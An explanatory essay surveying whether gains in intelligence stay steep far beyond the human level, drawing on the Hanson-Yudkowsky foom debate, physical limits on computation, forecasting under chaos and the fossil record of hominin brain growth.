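# Do Gains in Intelligence Stay Steep Far Beyond the Human Level?

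## What the question asks and how steepness is measured

People who study the future of artificial intelligence disagree about how much ability a mind gains from a given amount of effort, whether that effort is natural selection, computing power or researchers' labour. Around the human level, a moderate amount of effort seems to have produced a large gain in ability. People do many things that chimpanzees cannot, with brains of broadly similar anatomy. It remains an open question whether minds far above the human level would keep gaining at that rate or whether the gains would shrink. The answer bears on how far AI systems could surpass people.

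The question took this form in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, an event they nicknamed "foom". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). One of Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking foom possible, given in *Hard Takeoff* (2008), was that constant selection pressure had improved the brains of human ancestors at a steady or rising rate, whereas diminishing returns would have made the rate fall.

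Members of the forum LessWrong later reread the debate post by post and discussed the limits of that reason in the thread *Seq Rerun AI Go Foom*. One commenter asked why each step up in intelligence should not need a harder insight than the step before. Another answered that, if selection pressure had not been growing, Yudkowsky's history implied a steep slope of "intelligence per optimization pressure applied" around the human level. When challenged that the slope from chimpanzee to human might not continue from human to superintelligence, the second commenter agreed, saying that Yudkowsky's reason mostly concerned the region near human intelligence and that there was "no consensus" on how far the steep part extends.

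### The two axes

Steepness is the slope of a curve that plots capability against optimisation pressure. Optimisation pressure is the effort spent on improving a mind, and capability is how well a system performs on a stated range of tasks, measured on a stated scale. The curve is steep where a further unit of optimisation pressure still produces a large gain in capability. Neither quantity has a natural unit, so everyone who draws the curve chooses a proxy for each.

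*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) puts evolutionary time on the bottom axis, as a proxy for accumulated selection. Other candidates are the computation used to train an AI system ("compute") and the number of researchers. The choice can change the shape of the curve. Michael Vassar, a participant in the 2008 debate, remarked that people seem to climb the chess rankings in proportion to the time they study, while a search program needs exponentially more computation for the same climb. Yudkowsky thought this was natural because the program was searching the raw tree of possible moves, while the person was searching the regularities of the game.

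Each stand-in also has its own defect. Selection pressure for intelligence may differ from one million years of evolution to the next. One participant in the LessWrong thread objected that as our ancestors became cleverer, their environment consisted increasingly of other clever people, which would have raised the reward for intelligence. If so, some of the apparent steepness came from rising selection pressure. With compute, the problem is that better algorithms also improve AI systems, and the two sources of progress are hard to separate. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, treats how they will be "causally intertwined" in future as an open question.

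The side axis is harder to measure, since most of its scales were built around people or a particular test. Chess players use the Elo rating, a scale of playing strength on which a 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one. It has no upper limit, but it covers only one game. IQ places a person within the human population, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 points. Fewer than one person in ten billion would have an IQ of 200, so there is nobody to calibrate that score against. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined learning that some future AI had an IQ of 6,455 and concluded that we would have no idea what it could do, since it might have only a set of tricks for intelligence tests.

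Researchers on language models often use pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Others measure the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, in hours of a skilled person's time. This scale has the advantage of reflecting real work, but it is hard to apply to tasks that no person could finish.

### Capability, effects and feedback

"Returns to intelligence" can refer to any of three relationships, and it is easy to shift from one to another in an argument. The first is how much capability optimisation pressure produces. The second is how capability affects the world. The third is how capability may speed up further improvement when a system improves itself. Whether gains stay steep far beyond the human level is strictly a question about the first, namely how much capability each further unit of optimisation pressure adds.

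Capability can rise fast without producing correspondingly large effects. The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. MIRI replied that this was stronger than anything Bostrom had claimed, and gave an example where the link would fail. If a discovery depends on first building a massive particle accelerator, the resources for building it may matter more than how fast anyone thinks. But in a winner-takes-all contest, a slight edge in skill can decide the whole outcome.

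Feedback is a separate matter, which Yudkowsky illustrates with a bond. An investor who spends the interest collects the same sum every year, so the total received after *t* years is *m* × *t*, where *m* is the yearly return. If the investor instead uses the interest to buy more bonds, the holding, *y*, grows in proportion to its size, d*y*/d*t* = *m* × *y*, and so grows as e^(*mt*). The bond's return is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from reinvestment.

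Reinvesting gains does not always make up for a poor return. Yudkowsky illustrates this in an argument he sets out for the pessimistic side. Suppose an AI puts an amount of work *w* into improving itself and gets back only log(*w*). If *w* is 1,000 and the logarithm is base ten, the return is 3. Adding that to the original work and trying again gives log(1,003), or about 3.0013, and a further round changes almost nothing. Someone outside could raise the return without limit by supplying more and more work, but a system that relies on its own gains stalls almost at once.

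In the debate, Hanson gave a historical example of feedback that disappointed. Douglas Engelbart's team, which publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, videoconferencing and hypertext in 1968, planned to use better tools to build better tools. But the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving its tools, and it dispersed after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community. His example is evidence about how fast a small group can bootstrap itself, but it provides little evidence about how much ability a given amount of optimisation would produce in a mind smarter than Engelbart's.

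### Diminishing returns and ceilings

Returns diminish when each further unit of input adds less than the one before. A ceiling is a level of performance that no system can exceed on a given task. People confuse the two, as the opening comment in *Seq Rerun AI Go Foom* does. Its writer imagined that each equal step up in intelligence was twice as hard as the last, and inferred that progress would level off towards a horizontal line.

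Rising difficulty does not by itself put a ceiling on progress. If the first step takes 1 unit of effort, the next 2 and the one after that 4, then *n* steps take 2^*n* − 1 units. Ten steps take 1,023 units and twenty take 1,048,575. Progress becomes very slow, and in practice people may give up, but enough effort would carry it past any level. Progress levels off at a limit only if the gains themselves shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. If equal amounts of effort add 1, ½, ¼ and so on, the total never exceeds 2.

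A slowdown in the data fits either picture, so it cannot show that there is a ceiling. Showing that requires a reason why no system could do better. In noughts and crosses, for example, careful play by both sides always ends in a draw, so a superintelligence could not beat a careful child. The headroom in a task is the distance between the best human performance and the ceiling, and in some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, it is zero.

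Yudkowsky accepted in 2008 that physics must impose limits somewhere, and held that they would not affect his forecast if they lay very far above human brains. He also asked why people who expect intelligence to use up the easy improvements first always assume these run out at or below the human level. This is a fair question for sceptics, but it doesn't establish whether the easy improvements run out slightly above the human level or far above it.

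### One player on four scales

The same progress can look steep or flat depending on the scale, even when the input is settled and no ceiling on skill is in sight. According to Yudkowsky, exponentially more computing power produces a roughly linear gain in Elo for chess programs. Suppose a player gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in compute, while its opponent starts out equal and never improves. Ignoring draws, the player's chance of winning with a lead of *D* points is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

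| Compute (multiple of the start) | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning one game | Chance of winning 100 games in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | practically 0 |
| 10 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.00007 |
| 100 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.90 |

For the same player, Elo rises by the same amount with each row, and the odds of winning grow tenfold. The chance of winning a single game jumps once and then hardly moves, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

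The scale on the horizontal axis matters just as much. The Elo line is straight only when compute is plotted in tenfold steps, as in the rows of the table. In ordinary units of compute, the first 400 points take 9 extra units and the third 400 take 900, so returns diminish. But the odds in this example equal the compute multiple, so each extra unit of compute raises the odds by the same amount, and returns measured in odds do not diminish.

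Which column matters depends on what the player is used for. Someone who needs to win one game benefits little from anything beyond the first tenfold increase. The last column matters when a single failure spoils the whole job, as in a long chain of dependent steps. In that case, nearly all the benefit comes after the single-game score has levelled off. These figures also assume a fixed rival. If the player always faced its own previous version instead, its chance of winning would be 0.91 at every step, for as long as the trend lasted.

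Language models raise the same difficulty. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines a model's accuracy as the reciprocal of its loss and finds that accuracy grows as the twentieth root of compute. Doubling accuracy would therefore take about a million times as much compute. Nobody knows in advance what a doubling of this kind of accuracy is worth in useful work, so the result may be less dismal than it sounds.

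A claim that gains are steep is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both scales. Changing the scale does not affect how systems rank or whether a better result is possible. Yudkowsky compared chess programs, computer chips, brain evolution and economic growth, and warned against expecting a single law of returns to cover them. He took the various curves as compatible facts about different kinds of investment.

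### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Some philosophers think the problem with the side axis goes deeper than the choice of units. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in a range of environments. There are many possible goals and environments, with no privileged way to weight them. One scoring model might give a system a general intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible one would give a very different number. They expect AI to be "strange", meaning superhuman at some things and poor at others, with errors that few people would make. This matters for graphs because intelligence cannot grow exponentially, or at any other rate, unless the values on the side axis can be put in order.

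Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares had already conceded much of this. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer no to the question *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* They add that gains in intelligence may meet bottlenecks and may not always lead to gains in power. But they deny that any of this creates a barrier near the human range. Animal intelligence is not a single number either, and people still far outclass chimpanzees.

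The argument for runaway improvement does not require a single number either. MIRI prefers a version by the philosopher David Chalmers, which refers only to programming ability and various reasoning abilities that tend to rise with it. How closely abilities rise together is an empirical question. Among people the link is strong. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, an essay on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, compares a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical test scores with one of 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands. The essay argues that since we find "strength" a useful word, "intelligence" should be useful too. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would answer that such correlations come from one species, and that machines with a different architecture need not share them.

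Yudkowsky and Soares have the better argument about whether intelligence hits a wall near the human level. A system that beats another at nearly everything is ahead under almost any weighting of the tasks, so nobody has to choose the weights. But this ranking doesn't show how far apart the systems are, which we need to know to measure steepness. The comparison with chimpanzees can support the claim that minds far above ours are possible, but it doesn't show whether the next unit of effort would produce a larger or smaller gain than the last. Answering that requires measuring gains task by task and stating the scale each time.

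## Limits set by physics, computation and chance

Physics, mathematics and chance limit what any mind can do. If those limits lay just above the best human performance on most tasks, gains would have to flatten there, however steep they were between chimpanzees and people. Some researchers think the limits are that close, while others think most of them are too remote to matter.

### Speed and heat

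Many arguments for minds far beyond ours begin with the fact that neurons are slow. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) estimated that physics would allow a brain to run about a million times faster than a human one. At that speed, a year's thinking would take about 32 seconds.

Jacob Cannell, a critic of Yudkowsky, compares the speeds of brains and computer chips in *Brain Efficiency*. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, while chips run at about a billion cycles a second. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, while signals cross a chip's wires at roughly half the speed of light.

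Heat is the harder problem. A brain running a million times faster performs a million times as many operations per second. If each operation still uses the same energy, the brain's power rises from about 10 watts to 10 megawatts, and Cannell calculates that a brain-sized object would then become hotter than the surface of the sun. The speed-up therefore works only if each operation can use about a millionth of the energy it uses now.

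Landauer's principle sets a physical minimum on the energy needed to erase information. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), erasing one bit takes at least *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, that is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. By comparison, *Energetics of the brain and AI* cites a 1989 estimate by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle that the brain uses 5 × 10^−15 joules each time a nerve signal jumps between two gaps in the fibre's insulation, about a millimetre apart.

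| | Brain | Hardware or physical limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals per second | 1,000 | 1 billion | 1 million |
| Signal speed (metres per second) | 100 | 150 million | 1.5 million |
| Energy per step (joules) | 5 × 10^−15 | 3 × 10^−21 | 1.7 million |

Cannell thinks that ordinary computers do not have the slack for a millionfold speed-up that the last row seems to show. The bare Landauer minimum applies to a bit that is as likely to be wrong as right, and a bit that reliably holds its value against thermal noise needs 5 to 50 times as much energy. Most of the brain is wiring, and in Cannell's model a signal loses about that much energy for every nanometre it travels, which comes to about 1 watt for the whole brain. The synapses, where neurons pass signals to one another, perform something like multiplication, which adds between 0.1 and 1 watt. Since the brain runs on about 10 watts,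 Cannell concludes that it is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for a machine of its size.

Merkle's figure fits both views, depending on what counts as a step. If one jump of a nerve signal is one step, the brain uses more than a million times the minimum energy. But a jump covers about a millimetre, which is a million nanometres. If the minimum applies to every nanometre of fibre, the brain uses only about twice as much energy as it must.

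*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, argues that physics sets no minimum energy for each nanometre a bit travels. Moving a bit does not erase it, and a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. A machine could also recover much of the energy that holds a bit in place, so reliability need not produce extra heat. By its estimate, the minimum energy needed to multiply two eight-bit numbers is at most 0.32 electronvolts (a very small unit of energy), compared with Cannell's estimate of about 6,000.

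Cannell answered that the claim concerned only conventional computers, which discard the energy of every signal, and agreed that this qualification should always be stated. With the qualification, it is a serious engineering argument. A ten-watt machine much better than the brain would be hard to build with any technology now in production.

It has much less bearing on how capable a machine could become, because a machine need not run on ten watts. Intelligence Explosion's *Plenty of Room Above Us* points out that an AI could be the size of a building or a city. Efficient hardware also need not run the best possible program, and Cannell's calculation leaves out the methods of thinking that people learn. An Open Philanthropy report on the brain's computing power uses the analogy of counting the bricks in the only bridge you know, which tells you how many are enough but not how few would do.

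### Faster, more numerous or better

Yudkowsky and Soares make a more cautious estimate of speed in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* They assume that neurons fire a hundred times a second and that a machine needs a thousand transistor operations in sequence to do the work of each firing. On these assumptions, the machine would still think 10,000 times faster than a person, doing a year's thinking in under an hour.

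Improving the quality of thought is a separate matter from increasing its speed. A faster mind reaches the same conclusions sooner. If it lacks the idea that a problem needs, speed gives it more attempts at finding it, but they may all fail.

Hardware may make it easier to run many artificial minds than to run one very fast. Cannell calculates that one graphics chip from 2021 could do the arithmetic of a brain-sized network at the brain's pace, but could store less than a thousandth of the network. Holding the whole network would take about 1,000 chips, which could run 1,000 copies of it at once. Cannell thinks that if engineers eventually matched the brain's efficiency, the world's near-future power supply could support up to a trillion such agents. So even if the brain is highly efficient, there could be more than a hundred artificial minds per living person.

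In the pessimistic scenario that Yudkowsky sketches, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann get only logarithmically more done than one. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind are more hopeful in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They require artificial superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of fast, human-level AIs would count as superintelligent, even if none were individually cleverer than a person. But they regard it as an open question which tasks a group can do much better than its members. If many tasks divide well, a collective could keep improving long after its members had stopped.

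### The best possible agent

Genewein and colleagues also approach the problem from the top, by asking what a perfect intelligence would be. Two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, had earlier proposed a score for the intelligence of any agent. The Legg–Hutter score averages the agent's performance over every task that a computer could simulate, giving simpler tasks more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

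Here π is the agent, μ is an environment together with its rewards, and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect there. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit environment has a weight of about a millionth.

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It starts with every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and treats simpler ones as more probable. It updates those probabilities as observations arrive, and at each step it chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward. A specialist can beat AIXI at a particular task, but no agent has a better average. Its prediction method is also, on average, the most data-efficient possible.

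AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer can run it. Programs can approximate it and improve with more computing power, but the computing power that brute-force versions need grows very rapidly with each equal gain in score.

This gives the curve an endpoint, but nobody can say how far below it people are, because the score is uncomputable too. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure a program's length. Genewein and colleagues accept that this choice may matter in practice, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly argue that there is no privileged way to weight tasks. Because the score has a maximum, any curve drawn on it must eventually flatten, as a chance of winning does, even if other measures of ability keep rising.

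Genewein and colleagues think a plateau near the human level is unlikely, at least for groups of AIs. Their reasons have more to do with speed, memory and copying than with AIXI. They are less sure about single systems. One of them, Alexander Lerchner, has proposed that systems trained mainly on human writing may face an "abstraction barrier", recombining human concepts without forming new ones. The team thinks it highly unlikely that a model trained only on writing from before Newton could derive general relativity. If Lerchner is right, individual systems might stall near the human level while collectives kept improving. But the barrier would come from training on human writing, so systems that learned from raw observation and experiment might get past it.

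### Hard problems and good approximations

The same paper lists the limits that would bind any superintelligence. Some are extremely remote. Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation is about 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of matter, while estimates based on Merkle's figure give the whole brain at most about 10^16 operations per second. Other limits already matter, such as the time it takes to build things and run experiments, and the limited precision of measurements. There are also logical limits, because there are questions that no program can answer.

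Computational complexity looks like a better candidate for a limit near the human level, because many useful problems become harder very rapidly as they grow. A salesman who must visit 20 cities and return home has about 6 × 10^16 possible routes, and each extra city multiplies that number. No known method finds the shortest route quickly in every case. However, some of these supposed limits are only conjectures. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard such problems are.

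Even a proven limit of this kind usually concerns exact answers in the worst case. A method from the 1970s quickly finds a route through a set of cities that is at most one and a half times as long as the shortest, provided that a detour through another city never shortens a journey. Provably perfect chess would require a search too large for any foreseeable computer, yet programs play extremely well without it. To show that a superintelligence could not be good at something, a theorem would have to rule out good approximations as well as exact answers. Theorists know much less about which problems have good approximations.

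Good approximations can also leave little room for improvement. If a route is at most one and a half times as long as the shortest one, no superintelligence could shorten it by more than a third. The room is small because the problem is easy to solve approximately, although it is hard to solve exactly.

Genewein and colleagues suspect that, for many problems, the only way to learn how good a computationally feasible approximation can be is to find one and run it. They therefore expect theory to give few useful predictions of what a superintelligence could do. They prefer to extrapolate from measured trends, although such extrapolations become uncertain very quickly. If computing power keeps growing exponentially, they think capabilities could grow linearly, exponentially or at any rate in between.

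### Chollet's nearly round ball

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI can do, thinks people may already be close to a limit. The economics writer Noah Smith, in an essay republished by Asia Times, quotes posts from March 2026 in which Chollet called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Chollet compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, because further improvement hardly matters once the ball is nearly spherical. He accepts that clever people are not quite at the bound and that machines have advantages in speed and memory, but thinks people can get most of those advantages from external tools.

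The idea builds on *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which treats intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. Under this definition, an optimum exists because a finite amount of data supports only so many conclusions, but that doesn't show whether people are near it.

To be near-optimal learners, people would have to extract almost everything useful from what they observe. Cannell estimated that language models would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to match human performance. People look efficient beside those models, but the estimate doesn't compare them with an ideal learner. A primate's brain would also have to be capable of optimal learning. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), lists constraints that have nothing to do with the value of thinking,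 including the width of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and unreliable ion channels. It would be a coincidence if these constraints stopped brains from growing just where more intelligence stopped helping. This is still possible, since a small brain might learn efficiently from each observation.

The last bit of roundness would also have to be worth little. Smith's essay makes a different point, but it describes the mirrors that the German firm Zeiss builds for chip-making machines. If one were as big as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. A much rougher mirror would do for most purposes, but not for making the most advanced chips.

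Finally, tools and teamwork would have to make up for people's limited memory and speed. Smith doubts they can, because people who work together have to reduce every pattern to an explanation that someone else can follow. A machine can use a pattern too diffuse to explain. Language may be an example, since researchers failed for decades to write down its rules, but language models now handle it well.

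People could be close to Chollet's bound and still perform well below what is possible, because performance also depends on how much experience a system has had and how fast it can work. A machine that learned no more from each observation than we do, but made a million times as many observations, could be far more capable.

Smith nevertheless finds the idea plausible for some abilities. Smith writes that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like any fairly smart person when discussing where to have lunch. This may have more to do with the task than with intelligence, since even a brilliant choice of lunch gains little.

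### Chance and the limits of prediction

Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, writing for the research group AI Impacts, give two reasons why a superintelligence might do a task little better than people. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. Their *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) concentrates on the hard tasks, especially predicting chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially.

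If an error starts at size *d* and grows as *d* × e^(*rt*), it reaches a size *D* that spoils the forecast after a time of (1/*r*) × ln(*D*/*d*). If errors grow tenfold every five days, measuring the starting conditions ten times more precisely extends the forecast by five days, and measuring them a million times more precisely extends it by thirty. Returns to precision are therefore logarithmic, and they eventually stop because quantum physics limits how precise a measurement can be. Heninger and Johnson put the useful range of weather simulations at about ten days.

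Heninger and Johnson do not conclude that chaos makes intelligence useless. The long-run statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its path is not, although in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably. They also think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to control people precisely.

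Even when the ceiling on performance is low, people may still be below it, and the remaining gap may matter. Suppose that the best possible forecaster could correctly predict whether a share would rise or fall tomorrow 55 per cent of the time, and that people managed 51. A trader with those extra four percentage points could become very rich.

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence concluded that there must be a limit to how intelligent anything can be, because beyond some horizon uncertainty swamps every forecast, however much computing power goes into it. Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think people are near them. In tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best amateur forecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away. At least some of these top forecasters spent only a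 few hours a day on it, so tripling the horizon did not seem to take exponentially more work. Sotala adds that people can typically handle about three causal factors in a mental simulation, while computer models handle thousands of variables.

An agent can succeed without forecasting the whole future. A chess player cannot work out a winning strategy from the first move, but a stronger player responds better as the game unfolds. Sotala expects a superintelligence to have the same kind of advantage in the world at large.

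That is a good answer to the claim that unpredictability generally caps ability near the human level, but it is weaker evidence of how much room remains, because the forecasting results compare people with other people. An earlier study by Tetlock found that experts did no better than ordinary newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala quotes, ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Nobody, however intelligent, could have foreseen the course of that century before those three were conceived.

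Some feats, such as forecasting the weather on a particular day next year, are therefore beyond any mind. But a limit on performance does not determine how much performance improves with effort below that limit. Suppose the best person scores 10 on some task and the highest possible score is 1,000. With ten times the effort, one system might reach 900 and another only 12, and neither would break any law of physics or mathematics. To know which is more likely, we need evidence of how much performance has improved with extra effort.

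## What human evolution shows about returns to selection

Our ancestors' minds are the only ones known to have improved to the human level. Yudkowsky argues that they improved without diminishing returns. His premises are that natural selection worked in much the same way throughout the evolution of the hominins, the species on our side of the split from chimpanzees, and that hominin minds improved at a steady or rising rate.

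By his dates, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a brain not much bigger than a chimpanzee's, from *Homo erectus*. Another 1.8 million years separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. If each equal step in intelligence had needed ten times as much selection as the one before, the second step would have taken 32 million years.

A sceptic can reply that these are only three names on a timeline, and that the first step may have been a much bigger improvement than the second. Yudkowsky anticipates this objection and says that preserved tools, campfires and throats shaped for speech also seem to him to show steady or slightly accelerating progress. He more or less admits that he is judging by eye, and nobody has a scale of hominin intelligence to check his judgement against.

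He also argues that if returns had been falling steeply, the leading species would have slowed down and others would have caught up, as they have with poison. Millions of species are poisonous, and none is far ahead of the rest, yet only one species occupies the cognitive niche. This suggests that returns did not fall steeply, but we had close competitors until a few tens of thousands of years ago. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours, and they are absent today because they died out, not because they fell behind in brain size.

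The evolutionary record is stronger evidence against a narrower claim, that equal gains in intelligence always require exponentially more hardware. Over five million years, better brain design turned *Australopithecus* into *Homo sapiens*, while brain size grew far less than a hundredfold.

### Larger brains and the price of thinking

The argument is strongest on energy. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's supply, which could otherwise go to muscle, fat or the immune system. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking on 19 per cent. If extra thinking is worth little, for example because the animal can already outwit every deer it hunts, selection should favour a smaller brain that uses less energy. Instead, hominin brains grew until they were about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky compares this to the Jevons paradox in economics, in which more efficient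 lamps make light so cheap that people spend more on lighting.

A simple model shows how much this rules out. In the model, a brain of size *x* and efficiency *e* does an amount of thinking *ex* but reduces fitness in proportion to *x*, and selection settles on the size with the greatest net benefit. If the brain becomes four times as efficient, the best new size depends on how the benefit rises with the amount of thinking.

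| Benefit of thinking | Best brain size after the change | Thinking done |
|---|---|---|
| Rises as the square root | 4 times as large | 16 times as much |
| Rises as the logarithm | Unchanged | 4 times as much |
| Stops rising beyond the present level | A quarter as large | Unchanged |

So if better design caused the growth, the benefits of thinking were rising faster than a logarithm. Returns could still have been diminishing, as in the first row, where sixteen times as much thinking brings only four times the benefit.

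Better design may not have been the only cause of larger brains. In the logarithmic case, the best brain size also quadruples if using a given amount of energy reduces the animal's fitness by only a quarter as much as before, as might have happened when hominins ate more meat and learned to cook. It also quadruples if thinking becomes four times as valuable, perhaps because the neighbours have become cleverer. Either change would produce a larger brain without any improvement in the underlying returns.

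The benefit in this model is also measured in surviving descendants, and Yudkowsky separates two effects. A bigger brain may produce more ability, and more ability may produce more offspring. The second effect can be weak. John von Neumann, his usual example of extreme intelligence, had one child. The growth of the brain is evidence that both effects held to some degree over millions of years, but it doesn't show how strong either was.

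It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from size. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between people and chimpanzees lies in how the brain works, because selection can change the size of an organ quickly and would have produced us much sooner if size were enough. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel gives size a larger role. She and her colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, roughly what they would expect in a primate brain of that size. Where the neurons are matters too. An African elephant has about three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, and its cerebral cortex has only about a third as many as ours.

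Brain size and brain design probably reinforced each other. An innovation that costs $1 million and raises productivity by 1 per cent is a bad purchase for a $10 million company but an excellent one for a $1 billion company. Similarly, a better method of thinking helps an animal more if it has a bigger brain, and a bigger brain helps more if the animal has better methods. Yudkowsky suggests that this loop may have kept hominin brains growing when one might have expected the growth to taper off.

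### Whether selection pressure stayed the same

The premise that selection pressure stayed constant is the weakest part of the argument. Commenters on LessWrong objected to it early on, and Yudkowsky largely gave it up in 2013. He thinks selection on intelligence almost certainly rose, perhaps by a great deal, because hominins were increasingly likely to compete on brains rather than on physical traits such as a scorpion's armour. He thinks this rise alone could explain why progress seems to have sped up.

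The fossils fit that picture. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) collected the skull capacities of 285 fossil individuals spanning about seven million years to test whether brains grew in jumps, when new species appeared, or gradually within each species. The dates, species labels and family tree are all uncertain, so they ran each model on 1,000 versions of the data and the tree.

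They found that brain size, after allowing for body size, increased gradually within species, and that these increases account for the overall growth in brain size. Brain size grew faster in later species. The trend was shallow in *Australopithecus africanus*, steeper in *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens*, and steepest in Neanderthals. The correlation between a species' rate of growth and how recently it lived was 0.74, or 0.9 without the Neanderthals.

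Only eight species in the dataset had more than ten skulls, and 184 of the 285 skulls had no body mass estimate, so the team sampled one from the range for the species. But the results barely changed when they reclassified doubtful specimens or estimated body size in other ways.

This is good evidence for the premise that hominin brains improved at a rising rate, at least in size, but it counts against the premise of constant pressure. Püschel and colleagues reject the idea of one steady, low-level pressure towards larger brains across all hominins and infer that selection was stronger in some species and periods than in others. They also find the acceleration consistent with a feedback loop in which larger brains encouraged social life, culture, technology or language, and these in turn favoured larger brains.

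A fossil series shows only how fast brains grew, which is the product of the strength of selection and the growth produced by each unit of selection. If brains grew twice as fast in later species while selection on them was four times as strong, each unit of selection produced half as much growth. The fossils would look the same if selection had stayed constant and returns had doubled.

Yudkowsky has a reply based on the arithmetic of mutations. A mutation that raises its bearer's fitness by a small fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the size of the population. Take a population of 500,000:

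| Fitness advantage | Chance of spreading to everyone | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 6 per cent | 875 |
| 0.3 per cent | 0.6 per cent | 8,750 |
| 0.03 per cent | 0.06 per cent | 87,500 |

At 25 years a generation, the last row comes to more than two million years. Mutations with very small benefits mostly fail to spread, so evolution would have stopped if each improvement to the brain had been worth much less than the one before. He argues that the sceptic cannot answer this by appealing to stronger selection, because whatever the history of selection, each of the mutations that built our brains must have brought a reasonably large benefit.

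Gains in intelligence must have substantially increased the number of offspring. But the gains themselves may have been tiny. Yudkowsky concedes that tiny gains bring large rewards when everyone wants to mate with whoever seems even slightly cleverest, though he considers this a "baroque" way to read the evidence. But rivalry within a group of clever animals is a fairly ordinary explanation of hominin evolution, and it doesn't need mate choice. Anyone slightly better than their neighbours at forming alliances or spotting cheats may do much better than they do. This advantage comes from outdoing rivals, so a machine working on how proteins fold doesn't get it.

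The remaining argument is weaker than the 2008 version. Hominin evolution gives no sign that improvement stalled anywhere between chimpanzees and humans. It is consistent with roughly constant returns to each unit of selection, but also with returns that fell moderately while competition grew. The same arithmetic makes a collapse in returns unlikely.

### Better minds or accumulating culture

The step from chimpanzees to people looks enormous because people have achieved so much more, including landing on the moon. Much of that difference may have come from people's ability to build on what others have learned.

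Pope (2023) sets out this explanation in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. In most animals, almost everything an individual learns dies with it, and only genes carry improvements forward. Humans also pass on some of what they learn through culture. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, compared with one round of selection for evolution. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

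On this account, our ancestors' brains improved smoothly as they became larger and more efficient, but for a long time this made little visible difference. Progress sped up dramatically once culture began to accumulate, although individual brains had not suddenly become much better. Pope was arguing against people who expect AI systems to make a similar sudden leap in training. Developers do not run billions of steps of learning and then delete the results, so he thinks AI systems have no comparable source of sudden gains. He still thinks AI progress could become very fast if AI systems take over AI research.

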